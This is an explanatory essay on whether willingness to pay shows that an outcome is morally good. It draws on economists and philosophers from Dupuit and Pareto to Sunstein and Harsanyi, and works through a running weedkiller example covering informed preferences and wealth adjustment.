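# Does Willingness to Pay Show That an Outcome Is Morally Good?

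## What willingness to pay measures and what it is taken to prove

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Economists use it to value goods that buyers choose for themselves, such as tea or television sets, and goods that governments choose for them, such as cleaner water or a new road. People also use it in moral arguments. A seller whose product is criticized may answer that customers want it enough to pay for it, so supplying it does good. The preface to *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay on the ethics of such reasoning, describes a period when people used this reasoning in public debate to justify policies and defend commercial deals. According to the preface, many of them had never heard of Vilfredo Pareto, the economist behind it.

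### The measure

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bottle of weedkiller that costs $60 to make and sells for $80. The surplus from the sale is the buyer's willingness to pay minus the cost of supply, which is $40. The price determines how the buyer and seller split that surplus. At $80, each gets $20. At $95, the surplus would still be $40, but the seller would get $35 and the buyer $5.

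The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out this way of valuing things in *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844), while attacking a calculation by other engineers. They had found that French society paid 500 million francs a year to use the roads, and had taken that sum to be the roads' utility. Dupuit replied that if better carriages halved the cost of the same journeys, the engineers' rule would imply that the roads had become half as useful, even though the public would be 250 million francs better off. What people pay is only a lower limit on what a thing is worth to them. Dupuit argued that the proper measure was the largest sacrifice each consumer would make to get the thing, and that the consumer's gain was that sacrifice minus the price.

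In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall named the buyer's share of the gain "consumer's surplus" and illustrated it with a man buying tea. He would pay 20 shillings for his first pound in a year, 14 for the second, and then 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 for the next five. At a price of 2 shillings he buys seven pounds. They are worth at least 59 shillings to him and cost him 14, so his surplus is 45. The example also shows that willingness to pay applies to a particular unit at a particular moment. Someone who would pay $100 for one bottle of weedkiller may not pay $10 for a third.

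Willingness to accept is the smallest sum for which a person would part with something or put up with a loss. Dupuit treated it as the same number: he defined utility by what a consumer would sacrifice to get a thing, and then illustrated it with someone who would need 30 francs to give the thing up. The two can differ a good deal. Cass Sunstein, in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007), asked about thirty-five Harvard law students what they would add to their yearly water bills to cut a cancer risk from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000. The median answer was $50. Sunstein also asked as many students how much their bills would have to fall before they favored letting the risk rise by the same amount, and there the median was $100. (Sunstein converts the $50 into a value of $5 million per life saved, taking the change in risk to be one in 100,000. The difference between the two risks is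 really one in 3 million, which would give $150 million. The gap between $50 and $100 does not depend on the conversion.)

Budgets can explain part of such a gap, since people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand as compensation. Which number to use also depends on who has the right to begin with. If the public has no right to cleaner water, the relevant number is what people would pay to get it. If they do have that right, it is what they would accept to give it up.

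### From gains to efficiency

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off, by their own preferences, and nobody worse off. If the weedkiller affects only the buyer and seller, the sale is a Pareto improvement because the buyer prefers the bottle to $80 and the seller prefers $80 to the bottle. Few policies meet such a strict standard. In *What Do Markets Do?*, the philosopher Debra Satz gives the example of a new highway, which helps some businesses and hurts others along the old road.

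Economists therefore often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change counts as efficient if the gainers could compensate the losers in money and still gain. Suppose the weedkiller drifts over a fence and kills plants for which the neighbor would want $30. Buyer and seller gain $40 between them, so they could pay the neighbor $30 and keep $10. The sale is efficient even if the neighbor is never paid. Allan Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, stresses that the payments are theoretical, which is why economists also call this the potential Pareto improvement test. If the gainers really paid, everyone would support the change.

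The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that legal rules ought to be efficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, he meant that they ought to maximize society's willingness to pay. The economist Robin Hanson has also defended efficiency as a guide to policy.

### Three verdicts, and three routes to them

Calling a sale efficient does not by itself praise it morally, and moral praise might mean several things. A purchase is good for someone if it makes that person's life go better. An outcome is good if the world is better, all things considered, than it would otherwise have been. An act is permissible if it is not wrong.

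These verdicts can differ even in ordinary cases. Medicine that cures a tyrant is good for the tyrant but may be very bad for the world. A bookseller who sells a customer a dull novel leaves the world no better but has done nothing wrong. A shopkeeper who promised the last bottle of weedkiller to one customer, then sells it to another who needs it more, may improve the outcome and still act wrongly. In a harsher example from Satz, a slave system can be Pareto efficient because any change would leave the slave owners worse off, yet this does not weaken the objection to slavery.

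People draw moral conclusions from payment in three ways. They may treat it as evidence of benefit, reasoning that the buyer would not give $100 for something that did her no good, so supplying it makes things better. They may treat it as the buyer's own moral judgment, assuming that she must think the purchase good, or at least acceptable, and that the judgment of many such buyers deserves respect. Or they may treat it as consent, reasoning that the buyer and seller both agreed, so neither has wronged the other.

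Evidence of benefit is relevant to whether the outcome is good, while consent is relevant to whether the sale is permissible and can be so even if the product turns out to be useless. A buyer's moral verdict is a kind of testimony and could concern either question. In conversation, people shift between the three without noticing. Someone who has just heard that a product does its buyers no good will often reply that the buyers knew what they were buying, which addresses consent but not benefit. Sunstein finds no plausible argument that willingness to pay matters in itself. He ties its importance to welfare and treats respect for people's autonomy as a separate reason for honoring their choices.

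Economists have worked out the benefit route most fully. For the weedkiller it goes like this:

1. The buyer would pay up to $100 for the bottle, so she prefers having it to keeping any smaller sum.
2. What she prefers is better for her.
3. The more someone would pay, the more that person benefits.
4. Every benefit counts toward making the outcome good, whoever gets it and whatever it consists in.
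5. Nobody outside the sale loses more than the buyer and seller gain.

So the sale makes the outcome better.

If buyers are free to refuse, it is nearly true by definition that they prefer what they pay for. Dupuit relied on this in his example of a bottle of wine that cost 10 sous to supply and carried 5 sous of tax. Anyone who bought it at 15 sous must have found at least 15 sous' worth of utility in it, because the state could not force anyone to buy it. But the purchase shows only that the buyer wanted the bottle more than whatever else the money would have bought her.

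The step from preferring to benefiting is much bigger, and it is easy to miss because economists write "better off" for both. Satz accepts as obvious that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This principle is about what is good for people, but the Pareto test that economists apply is about what people prefer. Satz points out that measuring improvement by preferences is itself a normative assumption. Without that assumption, the principle doesn't show that the sale is an improvement.

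The argument needs the claim that paying more means benefiting more only when the sale harms someone. If it harms nobody, both parties gain and there is nothing to weigh. Once we count the neighbor's $30 of plants, we have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and we can use dollars to do that only if a larger amount means a larger benefit, even between different people. Marshall added up the surpluses of all the tea drinkers in London only after agreeing to neglect "for the moment" that a given sum means different amounts of pleasure to different people.

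Economists state the fourth premise, that every benefit counts, least often. Satz asks whether it is really an improvement if a slaveholder gets the additional slaves he wants, or a sadist gets the chance to inflict pain. Anyone who answers no rejects the premise as stated, no matter how much the slaveholder would pay.

### The case for relying on it

The inference is stronger than it may look so far, largely because buyers know things that officials do not. The buyer knows how badly the weeds bother her, how she feels about an afternoon of digging and what else she could do with $100. No official knows these things, and she could hardly write them all down. Dupuit's example of a town on a hill shows how many uses one person's demand can reflect. When a daily hectoliter of water costs 50 francs a year, an inhabitant takes one and uses it sparingly on personal needs. At 20 francs he takes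 four and scrubs the house every day, at 10 he waters the garden, at 5 he keeps up the level of a pond, and at 1 franc he takes a hundred and runs a fountain. A planner who wanted to value the water without looking at what he would pay would have to discover all those uses and rank them.

Willingness to pay also reflects how strongly people want things, which a show of hands does not. In a vote on whether shops may stock weedkiller, a gardener with a ruined vegetable patch would count the same as someone who slightly dislikes the smell. Dupuit thought political economy could measure the intensity of a wish only by its expression in money.

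Willingness to pay is also hard to exaggerate when people are spending their own money. Someone answering a survey can claim to value a thing at any sum, and Sunstein's students owed nothing whichever box they ticked, but a buyer gives up whatever else the money would have bought. Buyers can still hide how much more they would pay, and they have every reason to. Dupuit describes merchants selling goods from a single barrel as fine, very fine and superfine, at widely different prices, so that the customers who would pay more did so. An ordinary sale at $80 shows that the weedkiller is worth at least $80 to the buyer, but not whether the buyer would have paid another $20.

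One point in favor of measuring willingness to pay is that it can lower an estimate of a project's benefits as well as raise it. Dupuit imagined a town that uses 10,000 tons of building stone a year at 20 francs a ton. A canal opens up a distant quarry, the price falls to 15 francs, and the town now uses 30,000 tons. The engineer Navier's method compared the cost of carrying each ton by canal with the cost of carrying it the same distance by road. The saving was 87 francs a ton, which put the canal's benefit at 2,610,000 francs a year. But nobody would have paid to haul that stone by road. The first 10,000 tons yield a gain of 5 francs each. For the rest, Dupuit supposed that a tax raised in steps would show how much each batch was worth to its buyers. People would stop buying 7,000 tons at a tax of 1 franc, another 5,000 at 2 francs, and so on up to 5 francs. The total gain came to 96,000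 francs a year. Navier's figure was 27 times as high, and a government that believed it might have built a canal that was worth far less than it cost.

Markets also have a political appeal because they do not require people to agree about how to live. In Satz's example, the buyer and seller of a Bible may disagree completely about the book's importance and still agree on a price. Similarly, someone who loves a clipped lawn can pay for one without persuading a committee that prefers wildflowers that the lawn is worthwhile.

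In *Normative policy analysis based on Kaldor–Hicks efficiency violates scholarly transparency norms*, Gerrit De Geest gives a further reason, which concerns policy more than single sales. Anyone judging a legal rule should openly balance all its advantages and disadvantages, and balancing requires a common unit. This seems right, but it only partly supports willingness to pay. De Geest allows that the unit could be dollars, utility, welfare or happiness, so the case for money has to come from the other considerations, chiefly that money is much easier to observe.

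### Paretoville

The case for relying on willingness to pay is strongest in Sunstein's imaginary city of Paretoville, where everyone has the same income and wealth. Its citizens are deciding whether to buy something, such as a computer, an insurance policy or a small reduction in their risk of dying, and they know enough to decide sensibly. A government does not help them by making them pay more for it than they are willing to.

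Suppose that Paretoville requires a safer cap on every bottle of weedkiller, which raises the price from $80 to $105, and that a bottle without the cap is worth $100 to the buyer. If she values the cap at less than $25, the rule leaves her worse off by her own judgment, though the officials may sincerely believe that they have protected her. If she values it at less than $5, she stops buying weedkiller, because the bottle and cap together are worth less to her than the new price.

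The reasoning holds even if all the citizens are poor. If they would pay very little for a computer, forcing them to buy one takes money they need more for something else. Sunstein extends the point to places with unjust inequality. He argues that the remedy there is to give poor people more resources, and that making them buy things on terms they reject does not provide any. A government also cannot assume that people other than those it protects will bear the cost of a protection. After the United States enacted workers' compensation, nonunion workers' wages fell by almost exactly the expected value of the benefits they received.

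However, Paretoville supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. In Paretoville, a planner should not make people buy something for more than they would willingly pay, but it does not follow that whatever they would willingly buy is good for the world. Sunstein expressly sets aside malicious and sadistic preferences, which he thinks should not count, and claims that people have certain rights regardless of what they would pay. Equal wealth and good information make the second and third premises much more plausible, but not the fourth or fifth.

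### Ophelimity

Economists saw early that satisfying a desire is different from doing good. Dupuit defined utility by the most a consumer would sacrifice for something, but immediately added that this was not a rigorous measure of how far things satisfy human needs. A rich man might give a million francs for a kilogram of bread, and a poor man with nothing else to offer might risk his life for it, but it would be hard to say who was hungrier. In the extract *Jevons on Utility*, William Stanley Jevons took the will of the person concerned as the sole criterion, "for the time", of what is useful. Léon Walras was blunter in a passage on Quotewise's *Léon Walras* page. He wrote that it is a very serious matter from other points of view whether a doctor wants a drug to cure a patient or a murderer wants it to kill his family, but that it is irrelevant to the economist. In economic terms, the drug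 is useful in both cases, and possibly more useful in the murderer's.

Pareto found the word "utility" confusing, so he coined "ophelimity", from a Greek word for beneficial, to mean a thing's capacity to satisfy someone's need or desire, legitimate or not. As Fiorenzo Mornati (2013) explains in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, he kept "utility" for the capacity to benefit a person objectively, for instance in health or intellectual development. In Pareto's example, morphine has ophelimity for an addict because it satisfies a craving, even though it harms him.

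Later economists gave the name Pareto optimality to what Pareto himself called a maximum of ophelimity for a society. In Mornati's account of how he arrived at it, Pareto favored free trade and hoped to use pure economics to show that a liberal economy was better than one with extensive state intervention, but found that pure economics could not establish this. He drew the general lesson in *The New Theories of Economics* (1897), using strikes as the example. The economic results of strikes are a separate question from whether workers have a right to strike. Pareto wrote that a scientist does well to keep the two questions apart, but that anyone dealing with a practical case has to answer both.

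## Checking what the buyer knew

The woman who would pay up to $100 for a bottle of weedkiller prefers it to the $80 it costs. But the sale benefits her only if the argument's second premise also holds, that what she prefers is better for her. Suppose she wants to get rid of the moss in her lawn, and the product kills dandelions but not moss. She still prefers the bottle when she pays, but only because she falsely believes it kills moss.

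She could make other mistakes with the same result. She might know what the product does but overestimate how much she would enjoy a perfect lawn. Or she might have decided, on reflection, to stop spending money on the lawn, then give in when she passes the shop. (She may also not realize that the spray will drift onto the neighbor's plants, but that concerns the neighbor's interests, not hers.) Reading the label would correct her mistake about moss, but it would not help much if she misjudged her enjoyment or gave in to temptation.

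### Ways of getting it wrong

Ignorance about a product can greatly raise willingness to pay. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reports an experiment in which buyers stated how much they would pay for lotteries. Some sellers could hide the odds, show a highly selective sample of results, or do both. Buyers would pay twice as much when a seller did both as when the lottery was presented plainly, and hiding the odds raised their offers more than the selective sample did. Once the researchers controlled for what buyers believed about the lottery, the presentation no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that buyers offered more because they thought the lottery was better than it was, not because they found the presentation attractive.

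Buyers can stay ignorant even when the facts are available. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) contrasts two lines of research on financial products. In one, people did not always choose the index funds with the lowest fees, even after researchers made the fees easier to find. In the other, payday borrowers changed their behavior after researchers showed them, in a form that was easier to interpret, how their fees would accumulate. So checking that a seller disclosed the facts is not enough to show that buyers understood them.

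It is harder for buyers to predict how much they will enjoy something than to read a packet. Sunstein imagines Wilson, a very wealthy New Yorker who would pay $1,000,000 for a summer home in Aspen, Colorado. She would be better off with the money, because she would miss her friends and her life in New York, would not much enjoy Aspen and in the long run would not use the house. Nothing in the story suggests that she is wrong about the house itself.

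Smaller versions of Wilson's mistake are common. Sunstein reports that people who buy warm clothes on especially cold days are more likely to return them. College students predicted that the physical features of their dormitories would affect their happiness more than their social life would, but the features had essentially no effect. A student who paid extra for a nicer room because of that forecast would have wasted the money. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, found a similar error among grocery shoppers. They ran blind taste tests with the grocery chain Mariano's, comparing its store brands with the leading national brands in three kinds of product. Shoppers rated the store brands' quality very highly but expected to choose them only rarely. Bronnenberg and colleagues report that an overwhelming majority then chose the store brand.

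People can also be willing to pay too little. In another of Sunstein's cases, Andrews is poor and will not pay $600 for a health insurance plan, though it would make her far healthier and greatly improve her chronic back problem. Sunstein stipulates that she would gain much more from the plan than she would lose by giving up the $600, so her refusal does not simply show that she cannot spare the money. He suggests she may be short-sighted, or may have stopped wanting something she never expected to have. If we went by what these two women would pay, we would recommend the house and not the insurance.

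In *Utilities, preferences, and substantive goods* (1996), the economist John Harsanyi describes a smoker, Jack, whose smoking is not explained by ignorance or a bad forecast. After much soul-searching, Jack decides that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk to his health. He seeks medical help to quit, but he can seldom resist the urge to light up. Harsanyi points out that it is ambiguous whether Jack wants to smoke more than he wants to quit. Jack feels the desire to smoke more intensely and acts on it, but he would prefer to satisfy his desire to quit. His spending on cigarettes reflects only the desire he acts on.

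### Harsanyi's informed preferences

Harsanyi's remedy was to separate a person's actual preferences, which show in what he chooses and says, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment. In fact medicine A is the best, and B would be quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia. Ron would choose A if he knew the medical facts, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thought that welfare economics and ethics should go by the informed preference and treat the actual one as a mistake.

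This approach is attractive because it corrects Ron's beliefs without overruling what he cares about. Harsanyi insisted that we define a person's true interests by their own informed preferences, never by ours. He thought it would be morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by our values, and he doubted that anyone could show that our preferences were a better standard for someone else's interests than that person's own. His example was Peter, a gifted young man who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But an observer who says that Peter should have chosen mathematics because it is intrinsically more valuable is applying a standard that Peter may have no desire to follow.

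Addiction was Harsanyi's test case. An addict has strong reasons to stop, since the drug may ruin his health, work and family life, but also strong reasons to continue, since he enjoys the euphoria and dreads withdrawal. According to Harsanyi, only the addict's own well-considered judgment can settle where his interests lie. If he decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to quit even if he keeps buying. If he decides with equal care that he is better off continuing, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi expected most patients in severe pain to want to stay on their painkillers, but noted that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly.

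The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a different test. A desire would count as rational if the person still had it after repeatedly and vividly imagining the consequences of satisfying it and of not satisfying it. Harsanyi found this unacceptable. If an addict judges that he would be better off without his craving, he has no reason to change his mind merely because the exercise fails to remove the craving. He can try medication or hypnosis instead.

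On Harsanyi's view, nobody can tell whether a drug is good for an addict just from what the addict spends on it. Two people might each spend $50 a day on the same drug, even though one has thought it over and decided to carry on while the other has tried for years to stop.

Harsanyi also excluded preferences that he called spurious. Someone with an obsessive-compulsive illness may wash his hands extremely often, and might pay a great deal for soap, but he acts from an inner compulsion that goes against his true preferences. His other example was people who pretend to like what they think is fashionable or sophisticated and eventually convince themselves. The case for excluding compulsions seems much clearer than the case for excluding these tastes. A man who buys opera tickets so that his friends will think him cultured may get exactly what he paid for, and calling his preference spurious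 requires evidence that he is deceiving himself and not just his friends.

### Preferences as evidence

Harsanyi held that a person's well-being consists in having his informed preferences satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, because people do not always prefer what they think will benefit them, and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But they think economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor uses a high temperature as evidence of infection. The evidence is reliable when people are pursuing their own interests and can judge reasonably well what will serve them.

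A buyer can be fully informed and still not meet the condition about self-interest. Suppose a man pays $75 for a coat and gives it to a stranger, solely because he wants the stranger to be warm. He may know everything about the coat and never regret buying it, but the $75 he paid is not evidence that the purchase made his own life better. If we record a $75 benefit to him and then add what the coat is worth to the stranger, we may count the same warmth twice. Any pleasure he takes in giving counts as a separate benefit, but it may be worth much less than $75.

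Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argued that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Mark Sagoff went further in *Values and Preferences* (2007), doubting that willingness to pay has any connection with value for the individual or for society. He begins with a joke about a man who won $100 million in a lottery and died broke. The man spent half of it on prostitutes, drink and gambling, and said he had squandered the rest.

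Sagoff's doubt seems too strong. If a woman has bought the same tea for twenty years, we have good reason to think she likes it. But Hausman and McPherson's position needs more support than this. Alexander Sarch argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) that someone still has to show that people's self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of their well-being, or in some sense the best evidence we have. Their reliability probably varies by product. The tea drinker finds out every morning whether she was right about the tea, but someone who buys a summer home or a pension may choose only once and discover the result years later.

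### Recomputing the surplus

Harsanyi's view and the evidential view usually require the same correction when we judge a sale. We should use the buyer's informed willingness to pay, which is what she would pay if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Suppose the weedkiller buyer learns that the product won't kill her moss. She also has some dandelions, and would pay $45 to get rid of them. At a price of $80, she loses $35. The seller still gains $20, because the bottle cost $60 to make. Together they are $15 worse off, whereas her original willingness to pay suggested they were $40 better off.

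The table shows how the result changes with the buyer's informed willingness to pay.

| Informed willingness to pay | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | +$20 | +$20 | +$40 |
| $70 | −$10 | +$20 | +$10 |
| $45 | −$35 | +$20 | −$15 |

In the middle row, the buyer would not have bought the bottle if she had been better informed, but the total is still positive because the bottle is worth more to her than it cost to make. Customers' regret therefore does not by itself show that a sale was inefficient. But this sale left the buyer worse off, so the seller cannot defend it as a Pareto improvement.

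As before, a different price would only move money between the buyer and the seller. In the $45 case, together they would still be $15 worse off at a price of $95. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) contains a more general version of this result, for a monopolist whose customers misjudge their own preferences. Customers who overestimate a product pay more for it, but the extra money is a pure transfer to the monopolist. Total welfare falls only because customers end up with the wrong products.

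We can use the same method to find the loss from a sale that never happens. A second gardener might pay only $70 for the bottle, but $110 if she understood how well it worked on her weeds. At $80 she does not buy it, and she and the seller miss out on $50 of surplus. Andrews loses out on her insurance in much the same way.

Nobody can observe what a person would pay under conditions that do not exist. Harsanyi thought we could often infer it from the person's other preferences. For example, almost any patient would want the most effective medicine if he knew which it was. We can also look at the choices of people who know a benefit from experience. If most of them value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if he were better informed. Harsanyi made an exception for people who could not take full advantage of the benefit, such as those who find it hard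 to keep friends or who lack the education to enjoy a great book.

### What pharmacists buy

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) used the choices of knowledgeable people to study ordinary shopping. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, which had the same active ingredient, dosage and directions. The researchers wanted to know whether people who understood medicines would also pay the extra $4.30 for Bayer.

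"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" uses purchase records from 2004 to 2011 for a large panel of American households, whose members scanned the barcodes of their groceries and other packaged goods. In a survey, panel members gave their occupations and tried to identify the active ingredients of five national brands of headache remedy. The average respondent got 59 percent right and pharmacists got 89 percent. National brands made up 26 percent of the headache pills the average household bought, but only 9 percent in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping.

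Pharmacists differ from other people in ways besides their knowledge of medicines, so Bronnenberg and colleagues controlled for income, age, household type and other characteristics, and compared purchases in the same chain, area and quarter of the year. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. The gap was about as large among shoppers who were not currently employed, so free samples or staff discounts probably don't explain it. It almost disappeared among people who could name every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe. This is good evidence that the gap comes from what pharmacists know and believe about the products.

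The results for food give more support to relying on willingness to pay. Chefs chose store brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2 percent less likely to buy a national brand. For most foods, chefs too were willing to pay extra for the national brand.

Bronnenberg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do. If prices stayed the same, the national brands' share would fall from 26 to 12 percent. Consumers would gain surplus equal to 4 percent of earlier spending on these remedies, and retailers would gain 5 percent. National-brand manufacturers would lose 19 percent, so total surplus would fall by about 10 percent of that spending.

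Better choices could reduce the total because the researchers assumed that the two kinds of pill cost the same to make. In their model, even experts see small advantages in national brands, though too small to justify the higher price. An expert who buys the cheaper pill saves money but gives up those advantages, and society saves no resources. If manufacturers cut their prices in response, consumers would gain 15 percent and the total would hardly change. The researchers offer these figures as illustrations because the figures rest on strong assumptions about tastes and pricing. Still, they show why we need to recompute the whole surplus and not just the buyer's share. The gardener with the moss makes a more wasteful mistake than misinformed aspirin buyers, who mostly transfer money to manufacturers. Her bottle cost $60 to make and is worth $45 to her.

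### Who counts as informed

Whoever estimates informed willingness to pay has a lot of discretion. Someone who dislikes lawns could insist that no well-informed person would pay to weed one. Harsanyi recognized part of this problem. An observer has to define another person's informed preferences using the best information the observer has, so observers with different information will reach different answers. If the buyer defines her own informed preferences, they will match her actual ones, since she has the same information in both cases.

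So the estimate is fallible, but it need not be arbitrary. Anyone who says that the product does not kill moss can test it. If the buyer loves a clipped lawn, someone else's finding it dull does not show that she lacks information. An observer has much less basis for claiming that the buyer is mistaken about her own feelings. Sunstein can say that Wilson would not enjoy Aspen because he invented her, but we would have to know a good deal about a real person to say the same.

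Another worry is that information may change the buyer so much that her informed choices are really those of a different person. The philosopher James Griffin gave the example of someone who does not like caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi replied that this person has an informed preference for caviar eaten with a trained palate, but none for caviar eaten with the palate he has. This seems right, and it means that we should not count a sale of caviar to a novice as giving him the pleasure a connoisseur would get.

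The distinction is harder to maintain when a belief affects how well a product works. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that if believing in national-brand aspirin makes it relieve headaches better, informing people could make them worse off. An uninformed shopper who pays extra for Bayer may then be getting a better remedy, and we should not value it by what a pharmacist would pay.

Letting people correct themselves can reduce both worries. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They then showed the students where their choices conflicted with standard axioms of rational choice and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. This procedure leaves the final decision with the person whose interests are at stake, but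 it does not guarantee a good one, because someone can choose consistently based on a false belief.

A defender of willingness to pay could accept all this and reply that most mistakes are too small to matter. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that at current prices the average household would gain $7.92 a year from buying health products like a pharmacist or physician and food like a chef. If learning how would take more than $7.92 worth of time and trouble, the household does better to stay ignorant. Harsanyi made a similar point about a man who drinks coffee every morning without having compared it with every other drink. He might find something he likes more, but it would probably not improve his life much, and his habit saves him from having to decide. The losses may be small even in a complicated market. Keane, Ketcham and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of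 Medicare Part D Plans* that people choosing prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the American public health program, lost little on average from poor choices.

This is a strong reply for cheap goods that people buy often. But we cannot assume that people who remain ignorant have sensibly decided that the facts are not worth having. *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?* reports an experiment that found little correlation between how much appliance shoppers would pay for information on energy costs and how much that information would improve their choices. A small average loss can also hide large losses for a few people, so anyone judging a particular sale still has to ask who its buyers are.

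### Officials and the freedom to make mistakes

Even if buyers often make mistakes, officials may not choose any better for them. Sunstein accepts that officials are prone to the same forecasting errors, and that theirs do far more damage because they affect many people at once and are harder to correct. Allcott, Cohen, Morrison and Taubinsky analyzed experiments with two mild interventions, fuel economy labels on cars and health warnings on sugary drinks. Both moved average behavior in the intended direction, but in the researchers' model they may still have reduced welfare, because they increased the variation in how far people's choices were from the best ones. For example, a warning can help someone who underestimates the risks of sugar but frighten someone who already overestimates them.

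On the other hand, even when officials leave buyers alone, sellers may still influence their choices. In *Choice*, the economist Daniel McFadden discusses sellers who design and market products to exploit consumers' errors. An official may know less than the buyer about what she wants, but a seller who profits from her confusion has no reason to correct it.

People also object to paternalism because it interferes with the buyer, but someone can conclude that the weedkiller did her no good without proposing to stop her from buying it. Harsanyi thought that in a democracy we may use force to protect people from themselves only when they would otherwise suffer utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders. But he thought we are generally free to refuse to help, so although he had no right to take an alcoholic's drink away by force, he had no obligation to buy him another.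 Sunstein suggests that the best response to bad forecasts may be what he calls libertarian paternalism, in which officials use information and default rules to steer people toward better choices but let them choose otherwise.

Some people would say that making one's own mistakes is part of liberty. Sunstein agrees that overriding people's choices may insult their autonomy, and adds that it may frustrate them. That frustration harms the buyer, so we should include it when comparing policies. If banning the weedkiller would save her $35 but she would pay $40 to avoid being told what to do, the ban makes her worse off.

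Respect for her autonomy may be a good reason to let her buy the bottle, but it does not make the bottle more useful. Similarly, Sagoff's lottery winner had every right to spend his $100 million as he pleased, but he died miserable and broke. Autonomy also doesn't settle whether someone who misunderstands a product has really consented to buy it, or whether the seller should have mentioned the moss.

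## Adjusting for how rich the buyer is

Two gardeners want the last bottle of weedkiller in the shop. Both know exactly what it will do to their weeds and how much they will enjoy the result. One has $1,000,000 and would pay up to $100. The other has $20,000 and would pay up to $70. By the economists' measure, the bottle is worth $30 more if the richer gardener gets it. The argument's third premise is that whoever would pay more benefits more, which implies that the richer gardener would also benefit more from the bottle.

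The premise is fairly safe when we compare what one buyer would pay for two products. If she would pay $100 for weedkiller and $70 for a rake, she presumably expects more from the weedkiller, because spending a dollar on either means giving up the same other pleasures. But the two gardeners would give up different things. For the poorer one, $70 might be a week's groceries, while the richer one might not notice spending $100. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of money, meaning that the more money a person has, the less an extra dollar adds to their welfare.

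### Willingness and ability

Sunstein imagines a wealthy man, Jones, who would pay up to $1,000 for a new television, although he already has a good one and would gain little from another. Smith, who is poor and has no such television, would greatly enjoy one but would pay only $75. Each figure is an accurate guide to what that man should buy. Jones is better off with the television than with $1,000, and Smith would be worse off if he paid $80. But the figures don't show that Jones would benefit thirteen times as much from a television as Smith.

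The figures differ so much because willingness to pay depends partly on ability to pay. In another of Sunstein's cases, Jenkins is poor and disabled, and would pay no more than $20 for a change to her workplace that would enable her to work. The change would cost her employer $150. It is therefore inefficient by $130, yet Sunstein stipulates that Jenkins would gain far more in welfare than the employer and its customers would lose. Presumably she would pay only $20 for the chance to earn a wage because she has almost no money and cannot borrow against her future earnings. If a bank would lend to her, she might offer much more, even though the job would matter to her no more than before.

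### Turning dollars into benefit

To correct for wealth, we need an assumption about how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. A common one is that a person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Suppose someone with wealth *w* would pay at most *m* for a bottle. At that price the utility they lose by paying exactly equals the benefit *b* they get from the bottle, so:

*b* = ln *w* − ln(*w* − *m*) = −ln(1 − *m*/*w*)

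When the payment is a small part of the person's wealth, this is very close to *m*/*w*, the payment divided by wealth. The richer gardener's benefit is then about 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, and the poorer gardener's is about 70/20,000, or 0.0035. These numbers mean nothing by themselves, but comparing them shows that the poorer gardener would gain 35 times as much from the bottle, although he would pay less for it.

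The figure of 35 depends on the logarithm, which implies that doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Other assumptions can be described by making that value proportional to 1/*w* raised to a power, which economists call the elasticity of marginal utility. The logarithm corresponds to an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the poorer gardener would gain about 5 times as much as the richer one, and with 1.3 he would gain about 113 times as much. So we should not put much trust in the exact ratio. But the richer gardener would gain more only if the elasticity were below about 0.09, which would mean that the value of an extra dollar hardly falls as people get richer.

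The calculation also assumes that an extra dollar benefits everyone with the same wealth equally. Someone with $1,000,000 and a very expensive illness may need each dollar as badly as the poorer gardener does. A newly qualified surgeon may have more debts than savings but excellent prospects. The correction is therefore more reliable for large groups than for two particular people, unless we know something about their circumstances.

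Adjusting for wealth also means that the price affects how much good the sale does in total, not just how the buyer and seller share the original $40 surplus. If the buyer has $1,000,000 and the seller has $20,000, raising the price from $80 to $95 leaves the surplus at $40 but moves $15 to someone for whom each dollar does 50 times as much good.

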